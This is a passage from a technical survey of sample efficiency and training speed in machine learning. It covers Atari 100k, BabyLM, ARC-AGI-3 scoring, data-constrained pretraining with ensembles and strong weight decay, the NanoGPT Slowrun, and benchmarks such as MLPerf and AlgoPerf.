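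Their own method, MeanQ-BBF, trains five copies of BBF and averages their estimates, so that the copies' individual errors partly cancel. Each copy's targets depend on the estimates of all five, so each step takes 25 evaluations, compared with one for BBF. They compared MeanQ-BBF with ordinary BBF and with a single network about as large as the five copies combined.

| Method | Parameters | Score (human reference = 1) | Chip-hours relative to BBF |
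|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One large BBF network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The extra computation raised the score by 14% with the same number of interactions, and MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games. Enlarging the network instead used even more computation and made the result worse. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran every method at a replay ratio of 2 because they didn't have enough compute for 8.

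### Atari 100k in 2025 and 2026

Those scores come from Atari 100k, the standard test for learning from little play. Each agent gets 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play, because the program repeats each action for four frames. The test fixes the number of interactions and compares scores, so 0.84 and 0.96 don't show how many interactions MeanQ-BBF would have needed to match BBF.

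For each game, the score is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the human scores are fixed reference values from a professional player, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the human reference as a person given two hours with each game. With these reference values, DreamerV3 scores 6.8 in Boxing and 0.13 in Alien. Because scores vary this much between games, Feigenbaum and colleagues average only the middle half of all runs, which prevents a few easy games from dominating the result.

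EfficientZero V2 held the record as of July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling*. It is unclear from the 2026 results whether any method has overtaken it. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared their method only with versions of BBF. *NASDAQ* (2026) adds predictions of the environment to Q-learning and compares the resulting method with DreamerV3 game by game. The new method scored slightly higher in Alien (1,183 against 1,118) and much lower in Battle Zone (4,880 against 20,300). BBF passed the human reference in 2023 at its full replay ratio, so human-level play after two hours is no longer new, at least on average across these games.

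### Language models on a child's word budget

A human reference also raises the question of what the person had learned before the test. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, deals with this by counting all the words a learner has ever received. A 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 150,000 times as many, treating a token as a word. (*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* itself speaks of three to four orders of magnitude, which is closer to the gap for Llama 1.)

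BabyLM entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The contest's practical aim is to find methods that train well on little text. It also has a scientific aim, because experiments on models are more likely to apply to people if the two learn from similar amounts of language, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains.

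The budget limits the number of unique samples. Entrants may go through the text up to ten times, so a Strict model can process a billion words, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computation. The Slowrun contest also fixes the text and lets compute grow. The 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks learns by filling in hidden words, and changes which words it hides as training goes on.

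Scores under the 2026 rules are still modest. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compared the organisers' baseline, a version of GPT-2, with models that learn how to split words into pieces while they train. All were trained on the same 100 million words.

| Test | Random guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
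| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Average of all six tests | 42.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |

A model can learn a good deal of grammar from a hundred million words, but it does little better than guessing on the other tests in the table, most of which a 13-year-old would find easy. One team's results can't establish the best a model could do with that much text, but they suggest that people need much less text than these models to learn what the text is about.

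### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, takes the other approach and doesn't count anything that happened before the test. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on concepts nearly everyone understands, such as solid objects and gravity. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, equates action efficiency in these games with learning efficiency.

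The score for a completed level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels weigh more, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1, and an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40% for that game. An agent can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline. The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies this limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the official scorer applies it afterwards, as *VISTA* (2026) sets out.

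Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, h is the upper-median number of actions among those who completed it, such as the third best of four or five. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, so the baseline is stricter than the average participant's performance. But participants earned a $5 bonus for finishing a game however many actions they took, so they had no financial reason to use fewer.

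The best models scored below 1% at release. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the maximum under one set of conditions.

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch conditions, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

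A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two in use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores in the widely repeated comparison, 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, come from different harnesses.

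Memory made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning setting was "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score had tripled in the same way in July. An agent that forgets what it has worked out presumably has to use more actions to work it out again. The test therefore measures the learning efficiency of a model and its harness together.

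By the foundation's measure, Astra learned these games from less experience than people did. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. Models tended either to fail to work out a game or to play it with about as few actions as people.

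Because unfinished levels count as zero, a score of 62.7% could mean that an agent failed several levels and played the rest very well, or that it finished them all in about a quarter more actions than people. The action counts are closer to Dorner's S than the percentage score is. Scores on the 25 public games are even less comparable, since developers can prepare for them, and the foundation keeps these scores off its official leaderboard. Entrants to its contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, face different limits, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists as hidden games, one chip, no internet connection and nine hours.

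Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and simulated play inside the model are not counted, just as imagined steps are not counted on Atari, so compute can again substitute for samples. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas people cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### What comparisons with people leave out

Results on BabyLM and ARC-AGI-3 point to nearly opposite conclusions about whether machines learn as efficiently as people, because the two benchmarks count different samples. BabyLM models are trained on about as many words as a child encounters, and they do much worse than people. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra outperforms people with no more experience of each new game than they get, but it has already been pretrained on more text than anyone could read.

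Each comparison also omits some of what humans learn from. At 14 waking hours a day, a 13-year-old has had about 66,000 hours of sight, sound and touch. Much of what children know about falling objects or other people's intentions surely comes from this experience, whereas a text-only model has to learn it from words. Children also choose what to look at and ask questions. BabyLM counts none of this, so it understates how much data children use.

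Evolution's contribution is harder to measure in the same units. Evolution drew on the experience of countless generations, and a child inherits some of the results as a brain that is ready to learn. But the human genome is small, with about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. It could encode a good learning method and some basic expectations about objects and space, but nothing like 15 trillion tokens of facts. Pretraining therefore resembles a mixture of evolution and upbringing, and there is no rule for dividing it between the two.

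For ARC-AGI-3, the main uncertainty is what the models were trained on. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, and the foundation tries to keep systems built for the test off its official leaderboard. But it can access the models only through their developers' online services, so it can't inspect their training data. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the count of new actions would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model would cope with something unfamiliar.

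### Where samples are the scarce input

Simulated samples are so cheap that using fewer of them has hardly any value in itself. Dorner cites a system that produced a billion frames of a three-dimensional game for $25. A real robot, however, can't run faster than real time. At one action a second, it would need 28 hours for the 100,000 interactions of Atari 100k, and 19 months of continuous operation for the 50 million that DQN used for each game. Robots also break and need people to reset them. Training in simulation first reduces the amount of real experience they need, though calibrating the simulator also takes real data. Dorner adds that the shortage of real data might ease by itself once many similar robots work and pool their experience.

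Clinical data are scarce because a rare disease has few patients and nobody would let an untrained agent experiment on them. A system for recommending treatments therefore has to learn from records of what doctors have done. It can replay those records many times, but it can't explore by choosing informative actions, and better exploration was one source of the gains Dorner measured. He expects slower progress in learning from fixed records, so his doubling times are probably too optimistic for medicine.

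Expert-written examples are scarce because they take so much labour. If a specialist needs an hour for each worked example, a method that learns from 100 examples where another needs 1,000 saves 900 hours. Counting only the new task's samples makes most sense in such cases, since the buyer pays for each sample but starts with a model that is already pretrained. Checking answers is also costly. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that gathering knowledge of a field and building programs to verify solutions is expensive, and predicts that automation will come first where companies see a return on that investment.

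If a physical experiment takes a week per trial, one test rig gives 52 results a year, so a method that needs 200 trials takes almost four years and one that needs 50 takes less than one. That saving would justify a whole day of computation to choose each trial. More rigs would also help, but only with trials that don't depend on earlier results.

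## Trading compute for data when data run short

Web text has been the cheapest kind of sample, but developers of the largest language models may soon want more of it than exists. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. At these rates, there would be 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much compute after five years. The Chinchilla rule increases model size and text in equal proportion, so four times the compute requires twice the text.

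### How real the shortage is

FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains 15 trillion tokens, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). Llama 3 trained on the same amount. DCLM, a more selective collection, has about 3 trillion tokens, chosen from 240 trillion tokens of raw web pages. A developer who started with 15 trillion tokens and doubled the amount every year would need 240 trillion after four years. That is as much as the whole raw pool, including the nearly 99% that DCLM's creators left out.

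Developers can postpone a data shortage by reusing text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades quickly. Four epochs on DCLM's 3 trillion tokens would provide 12 trillion training tokens. Reusing good text can also work better than using poor text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on a collection ten times larger, with the same compute.

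The growth figure of 1.03 also covers only the web. Developers can license books and private archives, transcribe speech, or train on images and video. They can also put extra compute into reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on text. So each additional token of good text will probably cost more, but training seems unlikely to stall on a particular date.

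Another reply is that models can write the missing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, then trained a small model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The rewrites lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that without the rewrites, the model would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. Joining each document and its rewrites into one long document raised that factor to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

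These savings don't count the text used to train the generator. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from Llama. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same limited text, given enough compute and data, but training a capable one from scratch was too expensive for them. It is therefore uncertain how much synthetic text would help a developer whose best model has already been trained on all the available text.

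### Overfitting and weight decay

In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues looked for the training recipe with the lowest validation loss when training on 200 million tokens from DCLM, with no limit on compute and without using an outside model. Their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the Chinchilla study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest 10 million.

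They began with the standard recipe for scarce data, which is to make more passes over the text and use a larger model. Both changes helped at first, but then the models overfitted and the validation loss rose. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss they could get this way was 3.75. Muennighoff and colleagues had published a formula for repeated data, but it cannot predict such a rise because, under it, more epochs never increase the loss. They had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it.

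The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each optimiser step:

new value = (1 − ηλ) × old value − η × update,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and the update comes from the gradient. A parameter can stay large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. This favours patterns that recur across many documents over details of a single one. Developers usually set λ to 0.1, which at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks each parameter by 0.01% a step. Kim and colleagues found that their two largest models did best with λ = 3.2, over 30 times the usual strength, which shrinks each parameter by 0.32% a step.

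With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned, larger models were better at every size tested. The loss followed the curve

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 3.43.

### Judging a recipe by its limiting loss

Kim and colleagues propose comparing recipes by this limiting loss. Researchers usually compare recipes at equal compute, but the ranking can change as compute grows. A laboratory with far more chips than text wants to know which recipe will be best at the largest compute budgets.

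Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, do well on this measure. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. As they added models, the ensemble's loss approached 3.34, below the 3.43 that a single model would approach as its size increased. Three models were enough to get below 3.43. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues to the next word and each model tends to rely on only some of them. Models that start from different random values rely on different clues, so their average uses more of them.

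The best settings for a model in an ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made it overfit more, but averaging cancelled part of the members' errors, and the ensemble's limiting loss fell to 3.27. Increasing both the number and size of the models gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
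|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model found | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, settings for single use | 3.34 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, settings for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more models of ever-larger size | 3.17 |

To express these losses as savings in data, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe the loss followed

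loss = A / D^α + E,

where D is the number of unique tokens and E is the loss that no amount of text would remove. The fitted values of α lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and those of E between 1.89 and 1.96. Taking α as 0.235 and E as 1.9, the standard recipe at 3.75 is 1.85 above the floor and the combined recipe at 3.17 is 1.27 above it. To close that gap with text alone, the standard recipe would need (1.85 / 1.27)^(1/0.235), or about 5 times as many tokens. The study's own interpolation gives 5.17.

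The 5.17-fold figure is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, which nobody could train. It was extrapolated from values that were themselves extrapolated. Each curve for model size has three adjustable numbers and only four data points, so it would fit fairly well even if the true curve had a different shape. Retraining with other random seeds moved the estimated limit for single models by at most 0.02, but that tests only for noise, not whether the curve has the right shape. Kim and colleagues measured savings of 2.09-fold for one model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five. These savings are smaller but still large, and they don't depend on assumptions about infinite models.

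If each of the ensemble's five models made 16 passes over the text, as the tuning rule for ensembles implies, training took about 5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁹), or 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same compute would train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion fresh tokens, a hundred times as much text, so the recipe makes sense only for somebody who can't get those tokens.

### Making the ensemble cheap to use

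An ensemble also takes more compute to run than a single model, because every member has to process each request. Distillation can avoid most of this extra compute by training a single model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. A single model trained in the ordinary way had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

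More surprisingly, a student model trained partly on the output of a single teacher of the same size did better than the teacher. The student's loss was about 3.43, well below the teacher's, though neither had any outside information. Other researchers have found that training on a model's own output makes later models worse, but keeping the real text in the mixture seems to have prevented this here. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the student works like a small ensemble, because it combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from a different random start.

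Lower loss also led to better answers. On three tests of science knowledge and common sense, the best ensemble scored on average over 9% higher than the best model with ordinary weight decay. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running these tests, so they can't have tuned the recipes to the tests.

### Masked text and a scaling law for repeated data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used strong weight decay to re-examine a rival method. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and earlier studies had found that they beat ordinary next-token models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. They then gave both models strong weight decay. The ordinary model's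 loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from a poorly tuned opponent. (The figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the remaining difference doesn't prove that it is worse.)

Hiding tokens still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary training. The model predicted the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden, and they minimised

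loss on the original + λ × loss on the masked copy,

where λ now sets the weight of the second term. The model can't rely so much on accidental details of a passage if some of them are missing each time it sees the passage. The method lowered the loss at every model size and with every random seed, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. The price is a second pass through the network for each batch.

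The results on practical tests are less convincing. The largest gain was 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but masking only raised the score from 45.1%, which is worse than guessing, to 55.3%, which is a little better.

Xu and colleagues also tested the formula used in the Chinchilla study,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / U^β,

where N is the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Model size and data appear in separate terms, so the formula implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens would lower the loss by the same amount for any size of model. In the experiments, larger models gained more from the extra text. This makes sense because a small model can't absorb everything in even the smaller collection. Their alternative, called SoftQ, puts both quantities inside one term:

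loss = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The first term in the brackets dominates when N is small, so extra text hardly matters, but as N grows large the second term dominates and the amount of text determines the loss. The constant ρ controls how abrupt the transition is between these two limits. Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to results with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. SoftQ also fitted the earlier results from Kim and colleagues better, so its advantage extends beyond the data it was designed on.

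### The NanoGPT Slowrun

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest from the start-up Q Labs, gives entrants only 100 million tokens of FineWeb text to train on, and the lowest validation loss wins. The name is a play on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which text is plentiful and time is limited. Unlike BabyLM, Slowrun doesn't limit the number of passes through the text.

Three of the four tracks allow a machine with eight H100 chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours. The fourth is nominally unlimited but in practice capped at 64 chips for a week. The first entry, in February 2026, was a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 16 times the usual weight decay, which reached a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264 the next day.

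On 19 March, an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each (18 billion in total) reached 3.045. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* post of March 2026 claimed tenfold data efficiency for it, because a standard model would need a billion tokens to match it. Besides averaging, the ensemble used distillation, with each new model learning partly from the previous one. It also used looping, which sends the text through some of the network's layers several times, adding computation but no parameters.

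*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference losses that Q Labs uses for such claims. They come from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. The best nanochat model reached a loss of 3.0462 with 1 billion tokens and 3.0026 with 1.2 billion. Interpolating between these points gives the number of tokens nanochat would need to match an entry, and dividing that number by 100 million gives the entry's data efficiency. The table applies this method to the contest's records up to early May 2026.

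| Track | Date of record | Loss | Chip-hours, approximate | Data efficiency relative to nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 April | 3.332 | 2 | 4.4-fold |
| 1 hour | 26 April | 3.195 | 8 | 6.1-fold |
| 2 hours | 4 May | 3.144 | 16 | 7.5-fold |
| Unlimited | 19 March | 3.045 | 700 | 10.1-fold |
| Unlimited | 23 April | 3.001 | 2,200 | 12.1-fold |

Compute became a worse and worse substitute for text. Going from the one-hour record to the April record in the unlimited track took about 275 times as many chip-hours but only doubled data efficiency.

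In June, Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, reported a loss of 2.987, or 12.9-fold data efficiency. Their method, q0, gets many models out of a few training runs. Every two epochs it raises the learning rate sharply, lowers it again and saves a copy of the model. The high learning rate moves the parameters far enough that successive copies make different mistakes. After the first few copies, each new one also learns from its predecessor's predictions. Finally, q0 uses a small set of text kept out of training to set each copy's weight in the average. With 256 epochs in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. It matched those eight after about 56 epochs.

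The record run saved 480 copies and made 960 passes in total, so it processed 96 billion tokens. That is about 75 times as many as nanochat would need to reach the same loss in a single pass over fresh text. q0 is therefore about 75 times less efficient than nanochat in samples processed, although it is 12.9 times as efficient in unique samples.

### The baseline and the validation set

Much of the tenfold figure comes from the choice of baseline. Q Labs describes nanochat as a one-epoch baseline, so any method that reuses text starts with an advantage over it. Mandal and colleagues also trained their own model without any ensemble. One ordinary pass gave a loss of 3.802, which is 2.3-fold data efficiency on the nanochat curve, and four passes gave 3.365, or 4.0-fold. The more elaborate methods added a further factor of about 2.5 for the separately trained ensemble and 3.2 for the best q0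 run. These gains are similar to the 3.75-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured for an ensemble of five, relative to a baseline with its number of epochs already tuned. The two headline figures, 10-fold and 5.17-fold, use such different baselines that comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

The contest's original baseline was the speedrun code. In an online discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a reader objected that the speedrun's developers had optimised this code for speed, and suggested plain NanoGPT instead. The reply was that the speedrun code also learns from much less data than plain NanoGPT. If so, plain NanoGPT would have been a weaker baseline and made the multiple larger.

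Reusing the validation set is a smaller worry. By early May the contest had accepted 46 entries, and entrants had presumably tried many more ideas, keeping those that lowered the loss on the same validation text. Some of these changes may suit that text by chance. A few records improved on the previous one by only 0.002 or 0.003, while repeated runs of Mandal and colleagues' method differed by about 0.001, so the smallest improvements mean little. But chance can't plausibly explain the whole fall from 3.402 to 3.001 on a validation set of 10 million tokens.

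Small errors in loss matter more once loss is converted into a data-efficiency multiple. Nanochat's loss falls by just 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens. If choosing entries by their validation loss had made the best one look 0.01 better than it is, its multiple would be too high by about 0.5. Testing the entries on a fresh sample of FineWeb would easily settle this. For now, the best outside check is three question-answering tests. The average score on them rose from 64.4% for the eight separate models to 66.0% for the largest q0 run, but each test has a standard error of at least one percentage point.

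### From 100 million tokens to trillions

Llama 3 trained on over 9,000 times as many tokens as the largest set that Kim and colleagues tried, and Slowrun's set is even smaller than theirs. Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning methods work at larger scales. Kim and colleagues, however, predict that their saving will stay constant, because the fitted curves have nearly the same α and E. They found savings of at least fivefold at every amount of text they tested.

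The fitted curves are a weak basis for a prediction so far out. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve to results from much the same recipe (strong weight decay and an ever-larger single model) on text from the same collection. They estimate that a loss of 0.31 would remain however much text was used, whereas Kim and colleagues estimate about 1.9. At 15 trillion tokens, Xu and colleagues' curve predicts a loss of about 1.0 and Kim and colleagues' about 2.0. The setups differ, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but a disagreement this large means at least one of the curves is unreliable that far out.

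Part of the gain from repetition may also disappear in much larger runs. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the size Mandal and colleagues mostly used, one pass over 100 million tokens gives only 191 optimiser steps. A model may improve on its second and third passes partly because it has had so few steps in which to learn. A run on trillions of tokens takes millions of steps at that batch size, so it wouldn't gain from repetition in this way.

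Compute is the other obstacle. If model size has to grow in proportion to the amount of text, scaling Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five from 200 million to 15 trillion tokens would require five models of about 105 trillion parameters each. Training them would take some 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a million times as much compute as Llama 3 8B needed for the same amount of text. At that scale, developers can use a few extra epochs and stronger weight decay, but they don't have enough compute for the full recipe.

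These methods are more useful today for smaller, specialised collections. Kim and colleagues tried them on a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the whole collection. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the model trained on the whole collection used its designers' original settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so better settings might have helped the larger run too. Even so, a developer with only 4 billion tokens of good mathematical text could get about the same results as others got from 73 billion by training and running eight models instead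 of one.

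## Training speed as time to a fixed result

A developer with plenty of text and chips may care most about when a run will finish. Time to target is the elapsed time a training run needs to reach a stated performance, and training speed is its inverse. The figure means little unless the hardware is known. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. The same program took 90 minutes on eight of the older A100 chips, according to the notes that BlinkDL keeps in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*. The training method was the same, so the difference comes entirely from the chips.

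### Four ways to shorten a run

Elapsed time is training compute divided by the combined speed of the chips, so any change in it is the product of four factors:

old time / new time = (old compute / new compute) × (new utilisation / old utilisation) × (new peak rate / old peak rate) × (new number of chips / old number of chips).

Only the reduction in compute comes from a better learning method. Utilisation depends mostly on software engineering, each chip's peak rate mostly on the manufacturer, and the number of chips mostly on the budget.

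MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives examples of the last three. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the measure as how fast systems train models to a target quality. The table shows results for one model, DeepSeek-V3, from the November 2026 round. The times come from NVIDIA (2026), Google and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The last column gives each time multiplied by the number of chips.

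| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes to target | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |

In systems of 1,024 chips, the new Rubin chip was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300. But the fastest time of the round, 1.38 minutes, came from the GB300, because Nvidia used ten times as many of them. That time alone is therefore a poor measure of either chip.

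A faster time can also come from using more chips less efficiently. Nvidia's best time for Llama 3.1 405B was 10 minutes on 5,120 chips in late 2025 and 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips in June 2026. The run became 1.41 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips of the same generation, so it used 13% more chip time. By contrast, the best GB300 time for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips in June 2026 to 1.38 minutes on 10,240 in November. The extra chips account for at most a 1.25-fold gain, and the remaining factor of 1.17 presumably came from software. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports similar or larger software gains on unchanged hardware in that round, about 20% for AMD's chips and between 20% and 85% for Nvidia's.

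Lower-precision arithmetic is hard to assign to one factor. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8 bits raises the peak rate on the same chip. If utilisation is still measured against the 16-bit peak, the same gain appears as better utilisation. The switch also affects learning. Karpathy's nanochat project found that 8-bit arithmetic made each optimiser step slightly worse but much quicker, so the run needed more steps but finished sooner overall.

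### What each contest holds fixed

The main speed contests differ in which of these factors an entrant can change.

| Contest | Hardware | What entrants may change |
|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Any | Almost everything, including the model |
| MLPerf Training, Closed division | Any | Hardware and software, but not the model |
| AlgoPerf | One standard machine | Only the training algorithm |
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | Eight H100s | Model design, optimiser and software, but not the data |
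| NanoGPT speedrun, step-count track | No effect on the result | Only the optimiser and related settings |

DAWNBench, which began at Stanford in 2017, had the loosest rules. Its best-known task was to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, again allowing five guesses per image. In 2018 a team from the teaching group fast.ai did this in 18 minutes for about $40. The team saved compute by starting training on small versions of the images, but it also rented 128 chips. DAWNBench ranked entries separately by cost, which limited the advantage of renting more hardware, but neither the time ranking nor the cost ranking showed how much of a gain came from a better method. The organisers stopped taking entries in 2020 and directed people to MLPerf.

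According to the cloud company CoreWeave, MLPerf's Closed division compares systems on the same reference model. Entrants can adjust the batch size and a list of permitted settings, but they can't replace the model with one that learns from less data. The results are therefore very useful for comparing chips, networks and software, but almost useless for measuring progress in learning. The fixed model helps hardware buyers, who want to know how two machines handle the same job.

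The jobs are also much shorter than real training runs. MLCommons (2026) describes its test with GPT-OSS 20B as a "representative sliver" of full training, which keeps the cost of entering down. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at an optimistic 10¹⁶ FLOP per second per chip, this would need 86,000 chip-hours, compared with 137 for the benchmark on 1,024 GB300s. A test that lasts a few minutes can also largely avoid the chip failures and interruptions that a full run has to cope with over weeks.

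AlgoPerf, another MLCommons contest, isolates the effect of the training algorithm by having every entrant train the same models on the same type of machine. The tasks range from speech recognition to translation, so a method that suits only one network does badly. The contest also accounts for the search for good settings, which most speed records leave out. A new optimiser may train a model in an hour, but only after its designer has spent a hundred hours finding the right learning rate.

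AlgoPerf accounts for this search in two ways. In the external-tuning ruleset, the entrant specifies a range for each setting and the organisers try five combinations drawn from those ranges. Only the fastest time counts, and the organisers repeat the procedure with new draws and take the median. Because each draw has only five combinations, an optimiser that works only with very precise settings will probably fail. In the self-tuning ruleset, nobody tunes anything beforehand, and any search the algorithm does counts towards its training time. An optimiser called Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest in 2024, training about 28% faster than a tuned baseline. That gain is modest compared with the multiples many optimiser papers claim, but it already allows for tuning and holds across several kinds of network.

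### The NanoGPT speedrun

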